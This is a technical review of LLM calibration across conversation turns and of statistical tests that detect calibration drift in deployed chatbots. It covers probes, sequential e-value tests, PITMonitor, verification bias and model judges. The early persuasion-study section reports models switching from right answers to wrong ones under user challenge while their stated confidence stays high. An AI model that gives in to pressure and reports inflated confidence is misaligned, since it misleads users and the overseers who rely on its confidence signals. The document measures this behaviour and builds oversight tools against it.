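Zhang, Li and colleagues used ECE@T, the calibration error of the answers at turn *T* alone, to measure how a user's challenge affects calibration. They took 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, SciQ (school science) and NQ (questions typed into Google), and instructed each model to answer in one to four words.

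Whatever the answer, a challenge followed, drawn at random from eight messages. Some were mild ("Are you certain about that?"), one was rude, one claimed that most people would disagree, and one proposed an alternative answer. An older model, GPT-3.5, judged whether each reply matched the reference answer, so some labels are probably wrong. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, were:

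| Question set | ECE at turn 1, word probabilities | ECE at turn 2, word probabilities | ECE at turn 2, stated percentage | ECE at turn 2, with the researchers' probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.4 | 26.4 | 41.7 | 2.3 |
| SciQ | 7.3 | 21.6 | 32.1 | 6.4 |
| NQ | 24.1 | 35.0 | 51.1 | 6.1 |

The model became overconfident because it switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, and its confidence did not fall to match. Among conversations in which confidence rose after the challenge, an average of 23.7% across the three sets had gone from a right answer to a wrong one, and an operator who treated rising confidence as a good sign would be mistaken in those cases. The researchers reported only the best-calibrated of five runs for this part of the study, so a typical run may have been worse.

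Pressure worsened Gemma 2 9B's calibration less, raising its ECE on TriviaQA from 10.2 to 15.5 points. The effect of pressure therefore cannot be assumed to be the same across models.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

MTCal, the remedy proposed by Zhang, Li and colleagues, does not change the language model. A model represents each fragment of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and earlier research had found that these numbers contain some information about whether a statement is true. The researchers averaged the final layer's numbers and fed the result to a probe, a very small network that outputs a confidence figure. They trained the probe on 800 questions from each set to predict the accuracy of a group of answers with similar raw confidence at the same turn, which is a steadier signal than whether a single answer is right.

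With the probe, ECE at the second turn stayed below 10 points for all three models and question sets. This required training the probe on accuracy at each turn separately. When the researchers trained a second probe on accuracy pooled across turns, its ECE on TriviaQA was 8.4 points for all turns together but 21.3 at the second turn. The untreated model showed the same pattern, with 9.4 points overall and 26.4 at the second turn. Overconfidence at one turn and underconfidence at another can cancel out within a bin, so an auditor who computed one figure for whole conversations would have missed most of the problem.

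In an example from the paper, the system names Henry IV as the first Lancastrian king of England. The probe's confidence rises from 0.65 to 0.75 as the system keeps that answer through two challenges, then falls to 0.44 when it gives in and names someone else. A drop like that could trigger escalation to a person. But one chosen example does not show how often the signal would come in time, and nobody has tested it with reviewers.

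The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed commercial services do not have. It gives one figure per reply, even if the reply makes several claims. A probe trained on trivia worked nearly as well on the other two sets, but those also consist of short factual questions, so whether it would work on a description of chest pain is unknown.

### When the user supplies real information

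Long conversations bring new facts as well as pressure, and a model's confidence ought to rise as patients and clients add those facts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this with two guessing games, one in which a model works out a hidden thing from yes-or-no clues, as in Twenty Questions, and the city game described earlier. One model generated the clues while another guessed and indicated whether other answers still fitted. The researchers kept only games that ended in a correct and unique answer. They also added two sets of quiz questions whose clues get easier as they go on. Four models then gave an answer and a confidence figure after every clue.

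Since games differ in length, the researchers placed each turn by how far through its game it came. The third clue of six and the fifth of ten both count as halfway. Their measure, InfoECE, sorts answers by this position and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{InfoECE}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where *B* is the number of stages. It is more forgiving than ordinary ECE. If half the answers at one stage are 30 points overconfident and half are 30 points underconfident, the measure is zero.

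To test whether confidence rose with the clues, they used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of turns in a game. It subtracts the number of pairs in which confidence is lower at the later turn from the number in which it is higher, then divides by the total number of pairs, so τ is 1 if confidence rises at every turn. For confidences of 40, 55, 50 and 80%, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 4/6, or about 0.67.

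Stated percentages were poorly calibrated, with InfoECE mostly between 40 and 80 points. Agreement among repeated answers was usually the best calibrated method on the quiz questions. In the guessing games, the best results came from a new probe, P(SUFFICIENT). The software asks the model whether the clues so far leave its answer as the only possible one, and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence score. With Llama 3.1 70B on the city game, this method had an InfoECE of 5.3 points and a τ of 0.82, against 65.5 points and 0.17 for a stated percentage. The games may favour this method, because the researchers selected them with a similar test of uniqueness. With Qwen2.5 72B on the yes-or-no game, its InfoECE was 45.9 points, no better than agreement among repeated answers.

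A further experiment tested whether confidence rises merely because a conversation gets longer. The researchers replaced the next clue with a placebo, an exchange that added no information, such as "Is this a valid hint?" answered by "Yes." In the city game, Llama 3.1 8B's confidence on the ordinary true-or-false probe rose by almost 12 points after a placebo. P(SUFFICIENT) worked better in Llama 3.1 70B, falling from 14% to 3% after a placebo and rising to 28% after a real clue. It failed the test in Qwen2.5 72B, falling by 12 points after a placebo and by 13 after a real clue.

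The format of a test can also change the result. Putting all the clues into a single summary hardly changed accuracy, but the confidence of Qwen2.5 7B on the yes-or-no game, measured with P(SUFFICIENT), dropped from 63% to 13%. A hospital that checks calibration with one-paragraph case summaries may therefore learn little about a system that collects the same facts over ten messages.

### Neutral follow-up questions

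Many users ask for more detail without arguing or adding facts. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, studied whether a model's confidence changes as it builds on its own earlier answers. He tested three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with a question and four neutral follow-ups such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?"

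Claude's confidence fell by 3.2 points on average between the first and fifth turns, GPT-5.2's rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7, and Gemini's barely changed, although he had predicted that confidence would rise in all three. None of them changed on factual questions, where stated confidence stayed close to 100%. Almost all of the change came from open-ended questions, on which Claude's confidence fell by 9.4 points and GPT-5.2's rose by 2.6.

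This evidence is weak. Harshavardhan wrote 150 questions but used only 15 per model in these conversations, five of each type, so a single unusual answer could account for much of an average. He also scored open-ended questions as right or wrong, although they have no single correct answer, and recorded near-zero accuracy on them for Claude. The resulting ECE varies between turns in a way that gradual drift would not explain. For GPT-5.2, it goes from 35.5 points at the first turn to 5.9 at the fourth and 62.9 at the fifth.

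The control condition raises more doubt. When Harshavardhan asked Gemini the same question five times in separate conversations, ECE fell from 32.7 points to 0.5 at the second attempt. He interprets this as a natural improvement that long conversations suppress. But nothing carries over between separate conversations, so the model could not have improved, and a scoring fault is a more likely explanation. At most, the results suggest that confidence may move in different directions in different models, which a larger study could easily test.

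### Switching models in mid-conversation

An operator may also replace the model during a conversation, because of an upgrade or because the usual provider is unavailable, so the new model continues from another model's answers. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, a paper for the ICLR conference, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write all the turns except the last and another write the last. They tried every pairing of nine models, with 200 conversations per task, and compared each result with the second model's score when it wrote the whole conversation itself.

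One task was to answer ten linked questions about a passage, and the other was to follow instructions that accumulated over three turns. Of 72 possible switches, 16 made a statistically significant difference on the first task and 18 on the second, compared with about four expected by chance on each. GPT-5-nano followed all the instructions 13 percentage points more often after taking over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 did so almost 8 points less often after taking over from GPT-5-nano. In the reading task, the new model still had access to the passage but sometimes stayed consistent with its predecessor's answers instead of checking them against the text. If a health chatbot did the same, a misreading of a symptom could persist after an upgrade.

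Khraishi and colleagues measured task scores, not confidence. Calibration would worsen if switching models lowered accuracy while confidence stayed the same, but nobody has tested whether that happens. Their practical advice holds either way: operators should record which model wrote each turn, check the first answers after a switch, and replay old conversations through a new model before adopting it. Testing every pair of models may be unnecessary, because two figures for each model, its effect as predecessor and its sensitivity as successor, explained at least 70% of the variation. But a model's sensitivity on one task was a poor guide to its sensitivity on the other, so operators would need to measure sensitivity on their own kind of conversation.

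### The distance from real conversations

These experiments depend on questions with known answers, which makes calibration measurable but leaves out much of what patients, pupils and clients bring to a conversation. In the persuasion study, the challenges did not depend on whether the first answer was right. A patient who objects that a diagnosis sounds wrong may know something the system has missed, so changing the answer could be correct. In the guessing games, every clue was true and relevant, whereas people in ordinary conversation forget facts, contradict themselves and change the subject.

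Most of the models were also small. The calibration studies with the most reliable results used open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, because researchers could retrain them or examine their internals. The only study of calibration in large commercial models has the weakest design. None of the experiments tested adaptation by changing only the written instructions, as AMIE's builders did. The 20-point rise on TriviaQA therefore can't be used to predict how a clinic's chatbot will behave. A clinic would have to label its own system's real answers turn by turn, before and after each change, to find out.

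## Statistical tests that detect calibration drift in live use

A clinic that labels its chatbot's answers every day still has to decide when a gap between confidence and accuracy is too large to be chance. The obvious approach is to test each day's labels separately at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of an alarm on a day when nothing is wrong. Over many days, these small chances add up. If the system is stable and calibrated and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* days is

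$$1-0.95^{n}$$

If staff test each day's new data separately at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm while the system remains calibrated is 51% after 14 days and 99% after 90. Staff would investigate a false alarm every 20 days on average, and after a few of these they might ignore a real one.

### Why stricter or rarer tests fall short

The simplest repair is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of planned tests. With 90 daily tests, each uses a level of about 0.06%. Suppose the clinic labels 20 answers a day, all given at 90% confidence. At the 5% level, five wrong answers in a day trigger an alarm, but after the correction it takes eight. If accuracy falls to 75%, the correction lowers the chance of detecting this on any one day from 59% to 10%. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, an ICLR workshop paper, reports the same trade-off for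 common drift detectors. The correction reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss more real changes.

Testing less often also has drawbacks. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who updates her model and plans to test its calibration after a year. If she notices a strong bias after six months and tests at once, the ordinary p-value is invalid because the data influenced her decision to stop. If she waits, an opposite bias in the second half of the year may cancel the first, and the test may detect neither.

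### Monitors that use a moving window

Another common approach is to pool recent labels in a moving window. The hospital system in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* computes expected calibration error (ECE) over recent predictions with known outcomes and recalibrates when the error stays above a preset tolerance. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of COVID-19 patients in New York, used a window of 2,000 patients that moved forward 500 at a time.

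*The Window Dilemma* (2026) explains that small windows react faster, while large ones are more stable. If a calibrated system gives every answer at 90% confidence and an operator tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, chance alone produces a larger gap in about 23% of 50-label windows. With 500 labels, this happens in fewer than one in 1,000 windows, but at 20 labels a day the window takes 25 days to fill. For those 25 days after a change, the window still includes labels from before it, which dilute the newer ones.

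The size of an adaptive window does not have to be fixed in advance. The best-known method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent values and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN drops the older part and raises an alert.

In *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020) applied ADWIN to models that predict medical events. Their software maintains a curve of how often the event happens at each level of predicted risk, updated as new outcomes arrive. The distance between a prediction and the curve estimates that prediction's calibration error. ADWIN tracks these errors, alerts staff only when they increase, and returns the recent window of data, which staff can use to update the model. Davis explains in *Stabilizing Calibration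 of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* that the method works with any model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. It could therefore also take labels of right and wrong.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, later tested the detector on ten years of past records from US veterans' hospitals, covering almost 1.6 million operations. It led to two recalibrations of a model that predicted death, four of a model for pneumonia and six of a model for readmission. The updates kept the death and pneumonia models' calibration stable. But the detector pooled all patients, and the original pneumonia model's calibration had worsened for men while staying stable for women. A chatbot operator who pools all users could miss a decline that affects only one group, especially a small one.

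ADWIN limits the chance of a false alarm within one window. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that this limit does not cover the whole period of use, because the number of implicit tests keeps growing.

### Betting against calibration

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks the data. It can be understood as a bet against the claim that the system is calibrated.

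Suppose the system gives each answer with 90% confidence. A tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets that accuracy is only 75%. Each right answer multiplies the stake by 0.75/0.90, or 0.833, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.25/0.10, or 2.5. The tester raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

If the system really is calibrated, 90% of answers are right, and the average multiplier is

$$0.90\times\frac{0.75}{0.90}+0.10\times\frac{0.25}{0.10}=0.75+0.25=1$$

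The 0.90 and 0.10 cancel, so the average is 1 whatever accuracy the tester bets on. The expected stake therefore cannot grow, even if the tester looks at the results to decide when to stop. This also limits false alarms. If many testers each planned to stop on reaching 20, and more than 5% of them got there, their average stake would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible if the bet is fair. This result is called Ville's inequality, and statisticians call each multiplier an e-value.

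If accuracy has fallen to 75%, the stake tends to grow. Its natural logarithm rises by an average of 0.75 ln 0.833 + 0.25 ln 2.5, or about 0.092, per label. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the stake takes about 32 labels on average to reach 20 and trigger the alarm. If accuracy has fallen only to 85%, a bet set at 85% takes about 245 labels. Both figures are slightly low because the last label usually carries the stake past 20. They also assume that the labels are correct and the answers are randomly sampled, which the next section examines.

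If the tester bets on 75% accuracy and the true figure is 85%, the stake typically shrinks by nearly 2% per label, and the alarm may never go off. A tester unsure how far accuracy has fallen can split the stake equally between bets on 75% and 85%. Either half then has to grow 40-fold to set off the alarm alone, which takes about 40 labels if accuracy is 75% and about 300 if it is 85%. Arnold and colleagues instead choose each new bet by fitting a curve to the results so far. The bet stays fair as long as the tester sets it before seeing the next label.

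Real systems give answers at many levels of confidence, so the tester needs to say what accuracy to expect at each one. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, use a formula that converts a stated confidence *x* into an accuracy:

$$g(x)=\frac{\delta x^{\gamma}}{\delta x^{\gamma}+(1-x)^{\gamma}}$$

With δ = γ = 1, accuracy equals confidence. Lowering γ to 0.5 describes an overconfident system that is right 91% of the time at 99% confidence, 75% of the time at 90%, and 55% of the time at 60%. The tester can use *g(x)* as the bet for each answer. This needs only the confidence figures and the labels, so a customer of a closed commercial service can do it too.

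### When the change comes late

If betting starts long before the system's calibration changes, the tester loses most of the stake before the change. In the example, after 200 labeled answers from a calibrated system, 180 right and 20 wrong, the tester has about half a millionth of the original stake left. If accuracy then falls to 75%, the tester needs about 189 more labels to raise the alarm, instead of the 32 needed if betting had started at the change.

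A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by adding up the logarithms of the multipliers and resetting the total to zero whenever it would go negative. In betting terms, the stake is topped up to 1 whenever it falls below that. Franck and colleagues built such a chart for calibration and set its control limits (alarm thresholds) by simulation. Because the top-ups add money that the bets didn't win, a false alarm will eventually occur, and the designer can only choose how rare false alarms should be.

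Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, gives both kinds of guarantee in a study of mortgage forecasts checked monthly. With the error level set at 5%, a bet that starts once has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm. A rule that starts a new calculation every month guarantees only that a false alarm takes at least 20 months to appear on average. The operator of a chatbot that will run for years has to decide which guarantee is more useful. A few false alarms a year may be acceptable if each takes an afternoon's work to resolve, but not if each takes the service offline.

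An operator who knows the dates of updates can also start a new bet at each one. Keeping the total chance of a false alarm below 5% over ten updates requires a threshold of 200 for each bet instead of 20. Detecting a fall to 75% then takes about 57 labels instead of about 32. But this wouldn't help with unannounced changes, such as a provider altering its model or a new group of patients arriving.

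### How PITMonitor works

Farran's PITMonitor is an anytime-valid test for changes in calibration at an unknown time. For each new outcome, it goes through four steps.

1. **Transform the outcome.** The software finds where the outcome falls within the system's forecast, as a number between 0 and 1. If a forecast gave a 20% chance that a patient would wait ten minutes or less, and the wait was exactly ten minutes, the number is 0.2. This is the probability integral transform, or PIT. For a calibrated system, the numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
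2. **Rank it.** The software ranks the new number among all those so far, adds a random fraction to the rank below it, and divides by the count. If the 100th number is the seventh lowest, the result lies between 0.06 and 0.07. As long as nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so these results spread evenly even if the system is badly calibrated.
3. **Bet on the result.** PITMonitor divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 bins and bets that new results will fall where past ones did. Each bin starts with a count of one. After 300 results, a bin that has received eight of them has a count of 9 out of 400 and pays 100 × 9/400 = 2.25 times the stake, while an empty bin pays 0.25. If results spread evenly, the average payoff is 1.
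4. **Spread the stake over possible start times.** Since nobody knows when a change will come, PITMonitor divides the initial stake of 1 among bets that start at every label. The bet that starts at label *t* receives 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)), which gives a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on. These shares add up to exactly 1.

The software doesn't have to track each of these bets separately. If *e<sub>t</sub>* is the payoff at label *t* and *w<sub>t</sub>* the share that starts there, the total is

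$$M_t=e_t\,(M_{t-1}+w_t)$$

In the proof, shares that have not yet entered a bet count as cash. Cash keeps its value, and every active bet is fair if nothing changes, so the expected total stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the total then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. *M<sub>t</sub>*, the money in active bets, is always less than this total, so the 5% limit applies to it as well.

Later bets receive very small shares. If the tester in the earlier example divided the stake this way, the bet starting at label 201 would receive about 1/40,600 of it. After a fall to 75% at that point, the alarm would take about 147 labels, fewer than the 189 for a single early bet but far more than 32.

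After an alarm, PITMonitor estimates when the change happened. For each possible date, it compares how well an even and an uneven spread fit the results that followed, then picks the date with the strongest evidence for an uneven spread.

A drawback of ranking is that the signal fades as numbers from after the change accumulate, because new ones rank evenly among them again. A long stable history makes this worse because the bins have adapted to the old pattern, so PITMonitor may never detect a small change that follows years of stable use. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the counts from time to time.

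### PITMonitor against seven other detectors

Farran compared PITMonitor with all seven drift detectors in river, an open-source Python library. The data came from a standard simulation in which a neural network predicts a number from several inputs. In each of 10,000 runs, the relationship between inputs and outcome stayed the same for 2,500 cases and then changed. The change was sudden, gradual, or local at first and then spreading. The table gives the share of runs in which each detector caught the change and, in brackets, the average delay in cases.

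| Detector | False alarm before the change | Sudden change | Gradual change | Local, spreading change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% (77) | 96.2% (189) | 96.2% (1,919) |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% (27) | 99.1% (27) | 99.1% (115) |
| HDDM-A | 6.0% | 94.0% (60) | 94.0% (168) | 52.5% (2,032) |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% (405) | 90.0% (666) | 22.0% (2,050) |
| HDDM-W | 90.5% | 9.4% (15) | 9.4% (46) | 9.4% (586) |
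| EDDM | 91.3% | 8.7% (344) | 8.7% (562) | 1.6% (1,759) |
| KSWIN | 97% | 2.9% (16) | 2.8% (172) | 2.8% (656) |
| PageHinkley | 99.6% | 0.4% (1) | 0.4% (6) | 0.4% (70) |

PITMonitor's false alarm rate stayed below the proven limit of 5%, and it detected the change in every run that had no earlier false alarm. ADWIN did better on every measure, but its 0.9% false alarm rate was observed over only 2,500 cases and isn't guaranteed for longer use. For a clinic with 20 labels a day, PITMonitor's average delay would be four days for the sudden change and about three months for the spreading one, compared with six days for ADWIN.

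The comparison may be unfair to the river detectors, which Farran ran at their default settings. Four of them need right-or-wrong inputs, so Farran converted the numerical errors with an arbitrary cut-off. Tuning might have prevented many of the false alarms. On the other hand, the simulated changes probably made the network's predictions less accurate, and detectors that track errors can pick that up. PITMonitor should have its main advantage when confidence changes but accuracy doesn't, a case Farran did not simulate.

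PITMonitor's estimate of when a change began was off by an average of 1.2 cases for sudden changes and 6.8 for gradual ones. For spreading changes, it was off by more than 1,800 cases because the method tends to find the strongest phase of a change instead of its beginning. An operator who used that estimate to decide which patients to contact would miss many of those affected.

### Testing for miscalibration or for change

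PITMonitor tests for changes in calibration, so it does not react to a system that was always overconfident. If a chatbot has stated 90% confidence and been right 75% of the time since launch, its calibration has not changed, and any alarm would be false. Arnold and colleagues test instead whether the transformed outcomes are spread evenly, so their method can detect constant overconfidence. The simple bet against 90% can also detect it, after about 32 labels. Anyone who relies on a test for change therefore needs to check calibration at launch. Franck and colleagues do this by correcting the confidence figures on fresh data before starting their chart.

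Tests for change can also raise alarms about harmless changes. PITMonitor may raise an alarm when calibration improves, or when conversations merely get longer, unless the operator monitors each turn separately in the latter case. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) makes a similar objection to tests for change and proposes an alarm for language models that answer from retrieved documents. The alarm tests whether the rate of misses exceeds a set allowance. Its claim covers every version the operator deploys, so the test can continue through updates.

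Another drawback of testing for exact calibration is that, with enough labels, the test will detect errors too small to matter. The operator can allow for this by betting against a weaker claim, such as that answers at 90% confidence are right at least 85% of the time. A bet on 75% then multiplies the stake by 0.882 for a right answer and 1.667 for a wrong one. If accuracy is 75%, the alarm takes about 89 labels instead of 32.

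Xu's mortgage study shows that the two approaches can give different results on real data. The models forecast whether borrowers would repay early, and Xu tracked the calibration slope, which plays the same role as γ in the formula above. For a model left unchanged after 2015, the test for change signalled a fall in the slope in April 2018. That test gave a false alarm in less than 2% of simulations with a constant slope. The other test bet against the claim that the slope was still above 0.646, the tolerated minimum. The value of that bet never reached 20 in almost ten years, and the slope over the whole period was about 0.76. The model had therefore probably drifted, but not far enough to fall below the minimum. Xu ran the tests on past records, so no lender acted on the alarms.

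### What conversation does to the assumptions

Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users adapt to earlier replies and that each exchange becomes part of the context for the next, so a test cannot treat the turns of a conversation as interchangeable. In an extreme example, all six answers are right in 90% of conversations, and in the other 10% the system misreads a symptom and gets all six wrong. Answers given at 90% confidence are then calibrated overall. But if the tester multiplies the stake after every answer, a single bad conversation multiplies it by 2.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 244. The first conversation alone therefore has a 10% chance of setting off a false alarm, twice the limit promised for the test's entire run.

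The tester can either label one random turn from each conversation or average the six multipliers and apply the result to the stake once. As Arnold and colleagues note, an average of e-values is still an e-value, however closely they depend on each other. In the example, a bad conversation then multiplies the stake by 2.5. Both remedies slow the test and assume that separate conversations are independent. If the system remembers its users, the tester should average over all of a user's conversations. If 50 patients ask about the same drug recall on one day, those answers may all be wrong together, so the tester should average them too.

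Verdicts also arrive late, after eight weeks in the Boston study of AMIE. If one patient's diagnosis gives no information about whether the system was right about another, the tester can wait for the verdicts and then place the bets in the order in which the system gave its answers. Any alarm comes eight weeks late but is still valid. Betting in the order verdicts arrive would be a mistake, because patients with a wrong diagnosis may return sooner, and the early verdicts would then contain more errors than the rest.

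If outcomes do overlap, as in forecasts of an epidemic, the test needs a correction. When verdicts arrive *h* steps late, Arnold and colleagues split the bets into *h* series, so that each bet follows the verdict on the previous one in its series, and average the stakes. They also raise the threshold, which *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives as e ln(*h*)/α, where e is about 2.718 and α is the error level. For daily bets and a delay of 56 days, the threshold rises from 20 to about 219. Each series also gets a new bet only every eight weeks, so detection could take many months. Detection would be much faster if a reviewer gave a verdict on the day of the conversation, provided the reviewer is usually right.

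The labels also have only two values, right or wrong, whereas Farran's experiments used numerical outcomes. Arnold and colleagues adapt the transform to such labels by adding a random number. For an answer at 90% confidence, a wrong label becomes a random number between 0 and 0.1, and a right one becomes a random number between 0.1 and 1. If the system is calibrated, the results still spread evenly between 0 and 1. If only 75% of these answers are right, a quarter of the results fall below 0.1. Because of the randomness, two auditors with the same labels could get alarms on different days. Betting directly on whether each answer is right, as in the worked example, avoids this.

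With direct bets, a single wrong answer at a stated confidence of 100% makes the stake infinite, because a calibrated system would never give one. The models in Harshavardhan's study stated close to 100% confidence on factual questions, so this could happen quickly. An operator can cap stated confidence at 99%, but must set the cap before monitoring starts.

It is unclear whether anyone has run an anytime-valid calibration test on a deployed conversational system. Xie recommends sequential alarms for language models and suggests that an alarm could lead to human review or suspension of a feature, but reports no trial. Farran's evidence comes from simulation, Xu's from mortgage data, and Arnold and colleagues' from simulations and weather forecasts. An operator with stored transcripts and labels could start as Davis and Xu did, by running a test on past data and checking whether its alarms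 match the dates of known updates.

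## Which conversations people must review, and how their errors distort the measurement

The tests in the previous section assume that every label is correct and that the labelled answers are a random sample. A working service rarely meets either condition, because the people who supply the labels miss some errors and mostly read conversations that a rule or a confidence score has already marked as suspicious.

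### Why escalated conversations mislead

Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives 1,000 answers in a week. (The numbers in this and later examples are invented.) A nurse reviews all 100 low-confidence answers and finds 40 wrong. She also reviews a random 45 of the other 900, or 5%, and finds 3 wrong. Of the 145 answers she reviewed, 43 were wrong, or almost 30%. This is much higher than the system's real error rate, because she reviewed every low-confidence answer but only 5% of the rest.

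The remedy is to weight each reviewed answer by the inverse of its chance of selection:

$$\text{estimated error rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{reviewed}}\frac{w_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of answers the system gave, *w<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if answer *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *π<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that a person would review it. The 40 low-confidence errors count once each, and the other 3 count 20 times each because each stands for 20 answers. The estimate is (40 + 60)/1,000, or 10%.

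Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, and machine learning researchers call it the selective labels problem. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong if only some patients, chosen by their doctors, get a definitive diagnosis.

Weighting works only if the operator knows each conversation's chance of being reviewed and that chance is never zero. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the chance of review depend on anything known before the verdict, including earlier verdicts. But they set a minimum chance for every item and use a random draw to decide which items are reviewed. If the clinic never reviews answers above 95% confidence, weighting cannot show how many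 of them are wrong. It also cannot correct for a nurse picking the conversations that worry her, because her reasons are not in the records.

Measuring calibration requires less correction for how answers were selected than measuring the overall error rate. If answers are selected for review by confidence score alone, those reviewed at each confidence level are a fair sample of that level, and their accuracy needs no weighting. Expected calibration error (ECE) still needs weighting because it combines the levels. If user complaints also trigger reviews, measured accuracy will be too low even within a single level.

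The weighted estimate in the example is also imprecise, since one more error among the 45 sampled answers would raise it by 2 percentage points. Gao and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of reviews, the estimate is most precise when each kind of answer is reviewed at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of its verdicts. That standard deviation is about 0.49 for low-confidence answers here and about 0.25 for the others, so the nurse should review low-confidence answers only about twice as often, which means 26 of the 100 and 119 of the 900. This would cut the standard error from about 3.3 percentage points to 2.1, but she would find only about 18 errors instead of 43. Choosing reviews to protect this week's patients therefore makes the measurement less precise, and a clinic that wants to do both well has to set aside enough reviews for each.

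### How overconfidence defeats a threshold

Now suppose an update makes the same chatbot less accurate and more confident. The clinic keeps its threshold for escalation.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence answers, all reviewed | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong answers among them | 40 | 10 |
| High-confidence answers | 900 | 980 |
| Wrong answers among them | 60 | 140 |
| Wrong answers in a 5% sample of these | 3 | 7 |

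The system now gives 150 wrong answers instead of 100, but the nurse's queue has shrunk by four fifths and she finds a quarter as many errors in it. A manager who judged the system by that queue would think it had improved. Only the random sample shows the increase in errors, and it puts the new error rate at 15%. A rise from 3 errors to 7 in a single week could still be chance, so the clinic would need to keep sampling and use a sequential test to combine the evidence.

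Studies of escalation thresholds often ignore drift. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines a model that grades answers and passes uncertain cases to a stronger model, GPT-6. When the threshold was set with 384 labels instead of 96, the median share of cases passed on fell from 32% to 13%, and the risk of losing accuracy also fell. However, all the labels came from one pool of benchmark questions, and the paper notes that the experiment did not model a shift in the data. A well-chosen threshold could stop working after an update.

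Escalation also helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on the escalated cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reports a simulation in which a classifier was 92.7% accurate without review. Escalating cases to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while escalating them to one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

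### The outcome that an edit hides

In pre-send review, the reviewer corrects messages before users receive them, so the accuracy of the sent messages differs from that of the chatbot's drafts. If a chatbot drafts 100 messages, 20 of them wrong, and the reviewer corrects 12, users receive 8 wrong messages. The sent messages are 92% accurate, although only 80% of the drafts were right. The chatbot's confidence figures apply to its drafts, so a calibration test that used the sent messages would compare those figures with the wrong accuracy. Such a test would also understate any decline in the chatbot's accuracy. If the next version drafts 30 wrong messages out of 100 and the reviewer corrects 18, the error rate rises by 10 percentage points in the drafts but only 4 in the sent messages.

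Sometimes a reviewer's edit makes it impossible to observe the outcome of the AI's original advice. If a draft tells a patient that chest pain can wait until Monday, and the reviewer changes this to "go to hospital now", the hospital's records will show how the patient fared after going, but nobody will learn what would have happened if the patient had waited.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) addresses a similar problem in hospital software, where alerts change how doctors treat patients and therefore which outcomes can be observed. It proposes partly randomizing which cases trigger an alert, treating outcomes changed by alerts as missing, and weighting the rest. In simulations, this recovered the model's true performance. A clinic could not reasonably send patients dubious drafts at random, but it can have a second clinician judge the drafts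 later without seeing the edits.

For this, the operator must keep the unedited draft, its confidence figure, and the version of the system that wrote it. The reviewer should also record whether the draft was wrong, separately from the edit, because many edits change only the pace or tone.

### Grading everything with a model judge

*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) cites earlier work that calls the scarcity of labels the central unsolved problem in monitoring health AI after release. A clinic with 10,000 answers a month may be able to afford only 200 expert reviews. A second AI model, called a model judge, can grade all 10,000 cheaply, but it also makes mistakes.

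Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines the two. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula for an average:

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=1}^{U}g_j+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(z_i-\lambda g_i\right)$$

The first part uses the judge's grades *g<sub>j</sub>* on the *U* answers that nobody reviewed. The second part corrects for the judge's average mistake, using *L* answers that both a person and the judge graded, where *z<sub>i</sub>* is the person's verdict. λ sets the weight given to the judge's grades. When λ is zero, the formula is the average of the human verdicts.

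Suppose λ is 1 and the judge marks 8% of the unreviewed answers as wrong. In a random sample of 200, people mark 22 answers as wrong (11%) and the judge marks 14 (7%), including 12 that people also marked. The judge's rate is 4 points too low in the sample, so the estimate is 8 + 4 = 12%. This estimate is as precise as one from about 330 human reviews without the judge.

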